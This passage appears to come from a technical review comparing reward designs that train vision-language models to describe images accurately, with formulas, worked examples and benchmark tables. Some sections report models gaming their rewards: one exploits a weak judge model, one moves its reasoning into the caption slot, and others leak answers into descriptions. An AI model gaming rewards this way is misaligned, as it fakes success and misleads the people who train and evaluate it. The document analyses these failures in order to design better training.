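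The studies conflict on whether answers to visual questions improve. The PEARL audit found almost no change in perception errors, and vision scores fell in two of Li and colleagues' three model families, but the game-playing agents and the model trained on coordinate plots both improved. One likely reason is that the training tasks differ in how much they require the image. An agent can't reliably avoid holes it hasn't located, and a model can't read the lowest point's coordinate without finding that point, but a model can earn much of the reward in Geometry3K and ViRL39K without using the image. The tests also differed, as the agents answered questions about the environments they had trained in, while Li and colleagues used general visual questions.

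## Rewarding accurate statements about the image

When a model can earn much of its answer reward without using the image, a developer can also reward it for stating correctly what the image shows. A program then has to check those statements. Training sets provide reference answers for checking the model's answers, but they rarely list what each image contains. Methods differ mainly in what they check the statements against.

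### Scoring a response against a list of facts

Perception-R1 takes its facts from a stronger model's solutions. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro solve the 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K and discarded solutions with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model, then extracted the facts each remaining solution had taken from the diagram, such as "GE = 10". This produced a short list of facts for each of 1,442 problems. The lists cover only what a solution used, so they leave out details like the colour of a line.

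A right answer doesn't prove that Gemini read the diagram correctly, so Xiao and colleagues checked 100 of the problems by hand. They found minor perceptual errors in four, hence their accuracy figure of 96%. They also sorted the facts from 30 problems by source. Of 99 facts, 81 could come only from the diagram, 10 needed some reasoning and 8 repeated the problem's text. In GeoQA+, another geometry dataset, only 29 of 114 facts were visual, so a reward built on it would mostly favour reasoning steps and restatements of the question.

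During training, Qwen2.5-32B serves as the judge model. It compares a rollout with the list and marks each fact 1 if the rollout contains it and 0 if not. For $m$ facts with marks $o_1$ to $o_m$, the perception reward is the fraction present, and it joins the other rewards in a weighted sum:

$$r_v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}o_j,\qquad r=0.1\,r_f+0.9\,r_a+0.7\,r_v+r_p$$

Here $r_f$ is the format reward, $r_a$ is the accuracy reward and $r_p$ is a penalty for repeated phrases.

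One of Xiao and colleagues' test cases shows why the extra term might help. A diagram shows a circle with centre M and a line KL, 17 units long, that touches the circle at K. The radius MK is labelled x, and the part of LM outside the circle is 10 units long. The task is to choose x from four options. ML is x + 10 units long, so x² + 17² = (x + 10)² and x is 9.45.

The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 10 as the full length of ML, got x² = −189, and still chose 9.45, which counts as correct. After answer-only training, the model read ML as 17 and KL as 10, calculated 13.75, and also chose 9.45 because it "seems close".

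Suppose the list for this problem has four facts: KL touches the circle at K, KL is 17, MK is x, and the outer part of ML is 10. The table gives scores for a group of four rollouts, two of them modelled on those responses, assuming all four rollouts follow the format and avoid repetition.

| Rollout | Facts present | Reward without $r_v$ | Advantage | Reward with $r_v$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
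| Reads the diagram, right answer | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.58 | 1.70 | +1.06 |
| Takes 10 for all of ML, guesses right | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.58 | 1.525 | +0.54 |
| Misreads ML and KL, guesses right | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.58 | 1.35 | +0.02 |
| Reads the diagram, slips in the algebra | 4 of 4 | 0.10 | −1.73 | 0.80 | −1.61 |

The careful solution now gets about twice as much reinforcement as the better guess, and the worse guess gets almost none. The rollout with the algebra slip gains little, because these weights always give a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one. A right answer with no facts about the image still gets a reward of 1.0.

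### What the fraction leaves out

The reward counts the listed facts that appear and subtracts nothing for false ones. The judge is instructed to focus on presence, "not on its correctness or relevance", and it never sees the image. If the first rollout in the table had added that triangle MKL is isosceles, it would still have scored four out of four. A rollout that gave KL as 17 in one sentence and 10 in another might also get credit for that length.

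The reward measures recall (the share of true facts that the response states) but ignores precision (the share of the response's statements that are true), so extra statements can raise the score but never lower it. This may explain why the reward made responses more repetitive, as Xiao and colleagues found. The repetition hurt reasoning, so they added the penalty $r_p$.

### How much Perception-R1 gained

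The repetition penalty complicates the results, because it helps even without the perception reward. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each part switched on and off, with averages over the eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | Penalty only | Perception reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| MathVerse | 51.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| MathVision | 26.6 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
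| WeMath | 69.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 72.0 |
| MMMU | 58.0 | 57.2 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.2 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 42.4 |
| MMStar | 63.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| EMMA | 24.9 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Average | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 53.0 |

Each part adds about one point on its own, and together they add 2.4. Comparing the last column with "penalty only" gives the fairest estimate of the perception reward's contribution, 1.4 points. On MathVista, the score rises from 73.6 to 74.2, a difference of six questions in 1,000. It rises more on MMMU, from 57.2 to 60.8, and falls slightly on EMMA.

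Perception-R1 also outperformed plain GRPO on tests that put the question inside the image, scoring 50.1 against 47.1 on that part of MathVerse and 40.3 against 37.1 on that part of MMMU-Pro.

Xiao and colleagues then repeated their McNemar test on the same 50 MathVista problems to compare Perception-R1 with the original model. Only Perception-R1 read the image correctly in ten cases, and only the original model did in two (p = 0.04). In total, Perception-R1 read 30 images correctly, compared with 22 for the original model and 24 for the model with answer-only training.

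That test shows an improvement over the untrained model, but a developer deciding whether to add the reward needs the comparison with answer-only training, 30 against 24. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many images each of these two models read correctly that the other misread. If there were seven such images for Perception-R1 and one for the answer-only model, p would be 0.07, so the advantage is significant at the 0.05 level only if Perception-R1 misread none of the images that the answer-only model read correctly.

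### The judge matters more than the weight

Xiao and colleagues also trained with smaller judges from the same Qwen2.5 family, and the smaller the judge, the lower the benchmark scores. With a 7B judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, but the model scored lower than before training on MathVerse (46.1 against 47.4) and MathVision (24.2 against 25.1). They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model learned to write text that a weak judge accepts. The reward's weight mattered far less, probably because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

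Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of random noise by flipping a share of the 32B judge's marks. The benchmark average dropped from 53.0 to 51.9 with 10% flipped and to 51.5 with 20%. They call the method robust because both figures exceed plain GRPO's 50.6. However, the run with only the repetition penalty averaged 51.7, so the perception reward added no measurable benefit once 20% of the marks were flipped. Random errors are also less harmful than a weak judge's errors, since a model can learn to exploit mistakes only if they follow a pattern.

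Letting the judge see the image did not solve the problem. In another run, Qwen2.5-VL-32B received the image and the response and scored their agreement from 0 to 1, with no list of facts. The perception reward rose quickly and levelled off around step 100, and after that the accuracy reward stayed below Perception-R1's. The final model averaged 51.0 on the eight benchmarks, close to plain GRPO, and scored 66.3 on WeMath against Perception-R1's 72.0. A judge can go wrong much more easily when scoring general agreement than when checking whether a particular fact appears.

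Making the lists for the whole dataset takes only about 1.1 million generated tokens. Gemini's solutions also seem more useful as a source for these lists than as examples to imitate. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model directly on the 1,442 solutions, its MathVerse score fell from 47.4 to 39.1.

### Checking whether a caption is enough to answer

A developer can avoid the list of facts by using the reference answer to test a description. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, have the model write a caption, then its reasoning, then its answer. The language part of the same model then receives the question and the caption, without the image, and tries to answer. If it succeeds, the caption reward $r_c$ is 1, and otherwise 0:

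$$R=r_a+r_f+0.1\,r_c$$

In one example, a stem-and-leaf plot shows the number of boxes in each shipment, and the question is how many shipments had exactly 56. A model trained to write captions but without the caption reward explained only how such a plot works. With the reward, the model listed all eleven values, which someone would need to answer the question without seeing the plot.

The method requires no image annotation. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 question–answer pairs from 11 existing datasets. However, the method checks accuracy only loosely. It doesn't penalize false details that leave the answer unchanged, and a useless caption can lead to the right answer to a yes/no question by luck. The model can also put the solution in the caption. Xia and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the language model to reject any caption that contains reasoning or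 an answer.

That filter alone was not enough. With a weak KL penalty of 0.008, the model wrote a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. With the common value of 0.04, training collapsed at around 700 steps, and the model produced long, meaningless text. Lowering the penalty from 0.04 along a cosine curve prevented both failures. In runs on the chart dataset ChartQA, this schedule gave 64.6 on MathVista, compared with 60.9 and 60.7 for the two fixed values.

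After training on the full dataset, Visionary-R1 scored 69.4 on MathVista and 66.5 on MMStar, compared with 61.8 and 54.3 for plain GRPO. Smaller experiments suggest that the caption format accounts for most of that improvement:

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain GRPO | With caption format | With format and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | MathVista | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| ChartQA | MathVision | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
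| A-OKVQA | MMStar | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| A-OKVQA | MMBench | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

Between 58% and 71% of each gain appears when the model is required to write a description, even without a reward for its content. A developer testing a description reward should therefore include a run that requires the description but doesn't reward it.

### Asking a stronger model to check every sentence

*More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PeRL-VL, which checks the model's descriptions against the image itself. GPT-4o receives the image, the problem and the model's description. It marks each sentence for accuracy, then assesses whether the description would be enough to solve the problem without the image. The description reward $r_{\text{desc}}$ is 1 only if every sentence is correct and the description is sufficient. This covers both precision and recall, but a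 description with one wrong sentence gets the same reward as one that is entirely wrong.

They compared two ways of combining the rewards. One adds them, and the other makes the answer reward depend on the description:

$$r_{\text{added}}=0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}}+0.45\,r_{\text{desc}}+0.45\,r_{\text{ans}}$$

$$r_{\text{gated}}=0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}}+0.9\big[\gamma\,r_{\text{ans}}+(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{ans}}\,r_{\text{desc}}\big]$$

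With $\gamma$ at 1, the gated formula is ordinary answer-only training. A value of 0.5 gives a soft gate and 0 gives a hard gate. For a response in the right format, the rewards are:

| Answer | Description | Added | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | Fails | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | Passes | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | Fails | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

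Adding the rewards gives a lucky answer, which is correct despite an inaccurate description, the same score as a wrong answer with an accurate description. The hard gate gives the lucky answer only the format reward, but it also gives no credit for an accurate description when the reasoning fails.

On five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.3 with answer-only training, 66.6 with added rewards, 66.9 with the soft gate and 67.2 with the hard gate. Most of the hard gate's gain over answer-only training comes from HallusionBench, a test for invented visual details. Answer-only training lowered the model's score there from 43.8 to 37.7, while training with the hard gate raised it to 47.2. On the other four benchmarks, the hard gate beat answer-only training by an average of 1.2 points. The full PeRL-VL method, which starts with supervised training on text-only reasoning problems, averaged 68.8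 on all five.

GPT-4o also audited the reasoning in training rollouts. Among rollouts with right answers, the share with a flawed solution fell from 41.4% under answer-only training to 33.2% with the hard gate. Just and colleagues credit the gate with preventing this shortcut, but adding the rewards together without a gate gave 33.4%, so the audit is evidence for the description reward but not much evidence for gating. GPT-4o was both the judge in training and the auditor, so any errors it tends to miss would affect both. The answer-only baseline also didn't write descriptions, so it is unclear, as with Visionary-R1, how much of the improvement came from the format.

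PeRL-VL needs no prepared annotation, but it requires many calls to GPT-4o. Training ran for 100 steps with a batch size of 512 and 16 rollouts per question. If the batch size counts questions, training produced about 819,000 descriptions. With a hard gate, a developer could skip the GPT-4o calls for descriptions attached to wrong answers, since those descriptions can't affect the reward.

Just and colleagues also tried using Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge its own descriptions. Training this way beat answer-only training on four of the five benchmarks and did slightly worse on MMMU. The trained model scored 40.2 on HallusionBench, still below the untrained model's 43.8, so using the cheaper judge lost much of the benefit on the benchmark where the reward had helped most.

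### Covering the question's text as well

A model can also go wrong by overlooking a number or condition in the question. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VTPerception-R1*, therefore reward coverage of visual and textual cues separately. If $K$ is the prepared set of visual cues and $D$ is the set of facts in the model's description, then

$$\text{cov}=\frac{|K\cap D|}{|K|},\qquad R_{\text{vkey}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{cov}\ge\tau_{\text{hi}}\\0.5&\tau_{\text{lo}}\le\text{cov}<\tau_{\text{hi}}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

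where $\tau_{\text{hi}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lo}}$ are thresholds. The reward for textual cues, $R_{\text{tkey}}$, uses the same formula but looks for them in the reasoning. A third reward checks whether the reasoning and answer stay within the evidence:

$$R_{\text{cons}}=\frac{|F_{\text{ans}}\cap E|}{\max(1,|F_{\text{ans}}|)}$$

$F_{\text{ans}}$ contains the objects, properties and numbers in the reasoning and answer, and $E$ contains those in the description and question. A clear conflict, such as two different values for the same length, sets this reward to zero. The reward discourages the model from inventing facts midway through its reasoning. But the model also wrote the description, so this reward doesn't penalize an error there if the reasoning repeats it. The total reward also includes accuracy, format and repetition terms.

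Ding and colleagues trained their model in two stages, first with a cold start on 12,000 examples that contain descriptions, then with reinforcement learning using DAPO. The second stage raised MathVista from 66.4 to 71.0, MMMU from 50.6 to 52.2 and the science-diagram benchmark AI2D from 80.4 to 82.5. Those gains include the effect of ordinary answer rewards.

Shorter runs that each removed one reward give a better idea of what each reward contributes. Without the visual reward, AI2D fell from 80.8 to 78.8 and MMMU from 47.9 to 46.7, but MathVista rose from 65.0 to 66.6. Removing the visual reward lowered the average over six benchmarks by 0.6 points, less than removing the textual reward (1.1) or the consistency reward (1.3).

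Preparing it also takes a lot of compute. Several models of about 72 billion parameters write solutions to every problem, a judge filters them for correctness and coherence, and a further step extracts the cues from the best solution.

### Penalising the false words themselves

Perceval leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage of particular tokens. It is a process reward model, meaning a model that scores the steps of a response as well as or instead of its outcome. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained it to compare each claim about the image with the image and to copy out the exact words of any false claim. A program finds those words in the rollout and sets $m_{i,t}$ to 1 for their tokens and 0 for all others. Each token's advantage becomes

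$$\hat{A}'_{i,t}=\hat{A}_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|\hat{A}_i|$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value Min and colleagues chose, an advantage of +1.22 on the false words drops to +1.10, and one of −0.82 drops to −0.90. The absolute value ensures that a false claim lowers the advantage whether the final answer was right or wrong.

Perceval's correction is small, though. In a rollout with a right answer, training still makes the false words more likely, but by 10% less than the words around them. Perceval also has no effect when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward. It doesn't penalize omissions, so a model could avoid the penalty by making fewer claims about the image.

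On V*, which asks about small objects in large photographs, Perceval raised a 3B model's score from 80.1 under GRPO to 83.2 and a 7B model's from 84.3 to 86.4. V* has only 191 questions, so the gains amount to six more correct answers for the 3B model and four for the 7B. On MathVision, the 3B model's score rose from 23.4 to 26.3 and the 7B model's from 28.0 to 30.9, even though Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to perception questions and used ordinary GRPO for mathematics. Other results were mixed, with the 3B model losing 0.4 points on BLINK and the 7B model losing 0.7 on ChartQA.

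A stronger penalty ($\alpha = 0.3$) lowered the 3B model's V* score to 78.5, below GRPO's. Min and colleagues suggest that a large penalty suppresses the harmless words in a flagged phrase, such as articles and prepositions, along with the error.

Only the checker needs training data with perception labels. Min and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL models to generate responses with realistic mistakes, had Gemini-2.5-Pro mark the false claims, and fine-tuned 3B and 7B checkers on the results. At test time, the checker can also cut a response off before its first false claim and let the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the 3B model's V* score to 89.5, compared with 85.9 for a majority vote over 16 responses.

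The five methods penalise different mistakes:

| Method | Checks statements against | Effect of a false statement | Effect of a missing fact | Annotation before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-R1 | Facts from a stronger model's solution | None | Lower reward | A fact list for each problem |
| Visionary-R1 | The reference answer | None unless it spoils the answer | Reward lost if the answer needs the fact | None |
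| PeRL-VL | The image, through GPT-4o | Reward lost | Reward lost if the answer needs the fact | None |
| VTPerception-R1 | Lists of visual and textual cues | Penalty only if it conflicts with other statements | Lower reward past a threshold | Cue lists from several large models |
| Perceval | The image, through a trained checker | Lower advantage for those words | None | Marked errors to train the checker |

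Their benchmark scores can't be compared directly across papers. For example, Ding and colleagues measured Perception-R1 at 67.2 on MathVista, seven points below the score Xiao and colleagues report.

### Does describing the image first lose detail?

Visionary-R1, PeRL-VL and VTPerception-R1 all make the model describe the image before it reasons. *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) objects to this kind of separation, arguing that converting an image to language loses too much visual information for tasks that depend on fine detail. Its tests include three-dimensional captchas and Chinese ligatures, which are hard to describe in words.

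The objection applies most directly to rewards for sufficiency. Suppose a question depends on the exact shape of a curve. The model might answer correctly from the visual tokens but be unable to describe the curve well enough for someone else to answer. Under PeRL-VL's hard gate, that correct answer receives the same reward as a wrong one.

Ding and colleagues found that prompting the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the image before reasoning lowered its MMMU score from 46.9 to 44.0. When they gave it prepared notes along with the image, its score rose to 48.3. The larger 32B model improved slightly when it described images itself, from 60.6 to 61.3. These results suggest that the 7B model's score fell because its descriptions were inaccurate, and a reward can improve accuracy.

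Defenders can also reply that the description supplements the image rather than replacing it, since the visual tokens stay in the model's context. But the model may not keep using them as it reasons. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B became worse at judging claims about the image as its reasoning went on, until it was close to guessing. After training that rewarded correct judgements at several points in the reasoning, its accuracy stayed at around 0.9 throughout. A model can therefore still use the visual information late in a response, though it may need training to do so.

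*Learning When to Look* (2025) inserts short statements about the image throughout the reasoning, next to the steps that need them, instead of relying on one description at the start. Perception-R1 and Perceval would work with this format, since they check statements wherever they appear. Even so, Perception-R1's model started describing the image first without being told to.

A developer can directly measure how much information a caption loses. *CapGeo-Bench* (2025) tests models with a geometry figure alone, a caption alone, and both together. If a model does clearly better with both than with the caption alone, the caption has left out something useful. The same comparison is useful for checking an assumption in *Lost in Perception* (2026), which treats a model's score with a human-written caption as the upper limit of its reasoning. This assumption holds only if the caption contains everything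 the question requires.

Even a complete and accurate description doesn't ensure a good answer. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) describes process failures, where a model extracts the relevant evidence but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. Rewards for accurate statements don't address these failures. Of the five methods, only VTPerception-R1 rewards connecting the description to the answer, and removing that reward reduced its performance more than removing any other.

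## Testing perception with separate questions during training

Scoring free text requires a judge, and a model can learn to exploit a weak one. A developer can instead ask the model questions with short, known answers about the image and check its replies by rule. These questions test what the model can see when asked, which may differ from what it uses to solve the main problem.

### Building PEARL's checklist

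In PEARL, GPT-4.1 receives each training question with its image and answer, and writes several short questions, called probes, about the visual facts the solution needs. Zhang and colleagues allow probes that ask for one of four things: a fact in the image or question, a pattern that matters to the solution, the result of a one-step calculation, or something the known answer implies, such as a count. Each probe should test one basic skill, such as reading a label, and most are fill-in-the-blank questions.

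One example in GPT-4.1's instructions comes from a problem about the height of rhombus ABCD. The probe asks where diagonals AC and BD intersect, and the answer is O. The original problem names this point, but the model sees only the image and the probes, so it can't copy the letter. It could still guess, since textbooks often call such a point O. Running the probes without images would identify the guessable ones.

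Testing perception with separate questions requires reference answers. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model writes and answers its own sub-questions about the image. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer in the right format and −1 otherwise, so a wrong answer to a sub-question does not lower the reward if the final answer is right.

### From probe answers to an update

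PEARL puts all the probes for an image into one prompt and samples five responses, in which the model answers directly without writing out its reasoning. A rule marks each answer 1 or 0. With $K$ probes and $G$ responses, the reward for response $i$ and the mean reward are

$$R_p^i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_p^{i,j},\qquad \bar R_p=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}R_p^i$$

Suppose the circle problem with the 50° angle has three probes: which point is the centre, which angle measures 50°, and how many lettered points lie on the circle. These are invented results for five responses:

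| Response | Centre | Angle | Points on circle | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | 1.00 | +1.37 |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | 0.67 | +0.39 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | 0.67 | +0.39 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.33 | −0.59 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.00 | −1.57 |

The model got 8 of 15 answers right, so the mean reward is 0.53. If the mean were zero, PEARL would skip the main problem at this step, a rule that Zhang and colleagues call a fidelity gate. Otherwise it samples five full solutions, computes their advantages $\hat A_r$ from the answer reward, and multiplies each by the mean probe reward, capped at 0.5. The joint objective also trains the model on the probes, using the advantages $\hat A_p$ in the table:

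$$J=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}\big(\hat A_r\cdot\min(\bar R_p,\,0.5)\big)+0.1\,J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\hat A_p)$$

If two of the five solutions are right, their advantages before scaling are +1.22 and those of the wrong solutions are −0.82. The multiplier changes them as follows:

| Probe answers right, out of 15 | Mean reward | Multiplier | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Problem skipped | – | – |
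| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.50 | +0.61 | −0.41 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.61 | −0.41 |

Once the mean reaches 0.5, better perception earns no extra weight. Eight right answers count as much as fifteen.

PEARL also loosens DAPO's filter, which discards questions whose solutions all earn the same reward. PEARL keeps a question if the mean reward for either the solutions or the probes lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the model can learn from the probes even when all five solutions are right. However, some questions that pass this filter still give the model nothing to learn from. For example, if all five responses get the same two of three probes right, the mean probe reward is 0.67 but every probe advantage is zero.

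### What PEARL's parts contribute

Zhang and colleagues added the parts to GRPO in three steps, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K:

| Version | MathVerse | LogicVista | WeMath | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4 | 47.9 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| With training on the probes | 47.6 | 50.2 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| With looser filter and no KL penalty | 47.8 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 46.7 |
| With gate and multiplier | 50.8 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 47.9 |

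The probes account for 1.6 of the 3.7 points gained. The gate and multiplier add 1.2 points, but they were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The LogicVista score falls by 2.1 points in that step, or about nine of the benchmark's 448 questions.

In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the probe objective. The average was 44.8 at a weight of zero, 47.9 at 0.1, 46.2 at 0.5 and 45.2 at 1. If the zero-weight run kept the gate and multiplier, these two components contribute little unless the model also trains on the probes.

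Training only on probes helped less than training only on answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on Geometry3K and on MMK12, another reasoning dataset. The untrained 7B model averaged 40.1 on the six benchmarks. Probe-only training raised this to 42.4 with Geometry3K and 42.5 with MMK12, while answer-only training raised it to 43.0 and 43.6. Most of the improvement from probes came from WeMath, where the score rose from 36.2 to 46.8 with Geometry3K and 43.9 with MMK12. The MathVerse score fell from 41.1 to 39.2 and 40.4, respectively, so learning to answer simple visual questions didn't improve mathematical reasoning on every benchmark.

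Adding more probes didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues had a model write a detailed description of each image and derive a larger, finer-grained set of probes from it. PEARL averaged 45.5 with this set and 47.9 with the original checklist.

### Whether the gate blocks useful training

The gate skips a problem only when every answer to every probe is wrong. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of being right on each of 15 independent answers, it would get at least one right 79% of the time, and the gate would skip the other 21% of problems. Answers to the same probe tend to agree across responses, so the actual share skipped would probably be higher.

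A question provides no training signal when the model has no solutions to learn from and the probe rewards are all zero, which makes their advantages zero too. Zhang and colleagues expect the model to learn from other images and return to the harder problems later. That may not work for a rare kind of image, or when GPT-4.1 supplied wrong reference answers.

The multiplier affects more questions. At a mean probe reward of 0.1, a correct solution gets a fifth of the weight it would get at 0.5. The probe objective doesn't shrink in the same way, because GRPO normalises the probe rewards within each group. So on images the model reads badly, PEARL trains it less on solutions but keeps training it on the probes.

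This makes sense when right answers are mostly lucky guesses, but less so when a question can't be answered without the image, because a right answer then shows that the model saw something correctly. Ye and colleagues taught a model to find points on plots by rewarding answers to such questions, which it initially got right only some of the time. If the model also failed most of the probes for those plots, PEARL would shrink the answer rewards that could teach it to see. A developer can test for this by removing the multiplier while keeping the gate, and can check the gate by tracking whether skipped questions later pass it.

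### Answering again without the image

Vision-SR1 needs no probes because it reuses the training question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, use much the same test as Visionary-R1, in which the model has to answer again from its own description, without the image. The description reward $r_{\text{visual}}$ is 1 if this second answer is right and 0 otherwise:

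$$r=r_{\text{visual}}+r_{\text{ans}}+\alpha r_{\text{fmt}}$$

A successful description earns as much as a right answer, whereas in Visionary-R1 it earns a tenth as much.

The second answer tests whether the description is sufficient for that model to solve the problem. As in Visionary-R1's test, a description can pass because it leaks the answer, such as "angle OAB is 25°" in the circle example, or because the model guesses correctly. A complete and accurate description fails if the model makes an arithmetic error in the second pass. A developer can measure the effect of guessing by running the second pass with an empty description.

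Li and colleagues ran the control that a description reward needs, in which the model has to write the description but earns nothing for it. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Version | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| After the cold start | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| After RL, description required but not rewarded | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| After RL, description rewarded | 52.9 | 58.8 |

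The description reward adds 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. Most of the total improvement comes from the cold start, for which Li and colleagues used 9,000 filtered examples generated by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answers correctly after writing an insufficient description, which they call the language shortcut rate. A description counts as insufficient if Gemini-2.5-Flash fails to answer the question from it. With the reward, the 7B model's rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7% on MathVerse but rose on MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MM-Vet and VisNumBench. They report that the 3B model's average rate fell from 7.6% to 5.6%, but the eight rates they list average slightly higher with the reward than without it. The rate would also fall if the model put its answer in the description, since Gemini could then copy it.

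In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) identify such leaks as a key failure and add a check for them in their method, PRCO. One model writes four captions for each image and question, then answers eight times from each caption. A separate language model checks whether each caption gives away the answer. If it does, the caption's reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is the share of correct answers, so six out of eight gives 0.75. This is a finer measure than Vision-SR1's single pass or fail.

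PRCO hides the image from the answering step for the first 40 of 200 training steps. Miao and colleagues found that otherwise the model tends to ignore the caption and solve the problem from the image. The image returns after step 40, so a correct answer no longer shows that the caption was sufficient. On WeMath, PRCO made 39.2% fewer perception errors than the untrained model, while GRPO made 7.6% fewer. These results reflect the whole method, including the separate training of captions and answers, so they don't isolate the effect of the leak check.

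A developer could also prevent direct leaks by having the model describe the image before it sees the question. Yang and colleagues tested four models this way without further training. On average, the models scored 0.1 to 3.4 points lower when they answered from these descriptions than when they answered from the image. The drop could be larger on questions about details that a general description omits.

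### Finding an error planted in a caption

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks perception across the whole image with a single short answer. It starts with human-written captions averaging 196 words. GPT-4 replaces one phrase in each with a plausible but false alternative, such as a different object, colour or word on a sign. The model receives the image and the altered caption and has to copy out the false phrase. A string match supplies 90% of the reward, and correct formatting the rest. The team made 875,000 training examples from 384,000 captioned images.

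The reward is simple to compute but has weaknesses. The match tolerates extra words copied from the caption, and the rule as described sets no limit on them, so copying the whole caption would pass. An altered phrase may also contradict another sentence in the caption, which lets the model find it without looking at the image. Some original captions contain mistakes, which Wang and colleagues corrected for their test set. If such mistakes remain in the training data, a model that finds one instead of the planted error gets no credit.

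Training reduced invented objects in the models' own captions. Wang and colleagues measured this on 500 images with CHAIR, which gives the share of captions that mention an object not in the image. They also trained the same models directly on the original captions:

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Average of eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0% | 50.6 |
| 7B, trained to write captions | 25.5% | 48.4 |
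| 7B, ViCrit | 25.2% | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 59.8 |
| 72B, trained to write captions | 21.6% | 60.8 |
| 72B, ViCrit | 21.0% | 63.2 |

For the 7B model, the reduction is 14 captions out of 500. Caption training reduced invented objects almost as much as ViCrit did, so ViCrit's advantage is its improvement on general benchmarks. There is no answer-only run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that improvement ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

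The models also got worse at finding some kinds of error. On a test set of 607 captions with planted errors, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 35.6% overall but fell from 45.6% to 21.5% on errors in written text. The 72B model's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.3% on those errors and from 28.4% to 17.3% on spatial ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an imbalance in the training data. Developers who adopt this task should therefore control the mix of planted errors and track accuracy for each kind.

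### Testing the model partway through its reasoning

The probes in PEARL test perception before the model starts its solution. VAPO (vision-anchored policy optimization), from *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tests perception at several points during the solution. It aims to counter visual forgetting, in which a model relies less on the image as its reasoning gets longer.

The VAPO paper tested for this effect by stopping three published reasoning models partway through their responses and having them answer immediately. Accuracy rose with more reasoning at first, but on MMStar and HallusionBench it later fell more than two points below its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors made by one of these models, Vision-R1, as perception errors. For most of these, the model gave the right answer at some earlier stopping point. That measure is generous because one lucky answer at any point counts.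 Stopping at 60% of the response, the best of four fixed points, corrected only 8.8% of errors, and it could also make some right answers wrong.

Attention to the image also fell in a plotted example, though the image's share would tend to shrink anyway as the response gets longer. Stronger evidence is that showing the models the image again at four points during their reasoning raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points.

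VAPO turns this diagnosis into a reward. For each image, GPT-5 writes ten true and ten false claims without seeing the question. VAPO cuts each rollout at 20 random points, adds a claim at each, and has the model judge it with a yes or no. If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the position of the cut and $T$ is the length of the rollout, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\left(1.5\,\frac{a_k}{T}\right)$$

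Later judgements get more weight. With cuts at 10%, 50% and 90% of a response, the weights are 1.16, 2.12 and 3.86, so a model that misjudges only the last claim scores 0.46, while one that misjudges only the first scores 0.84.

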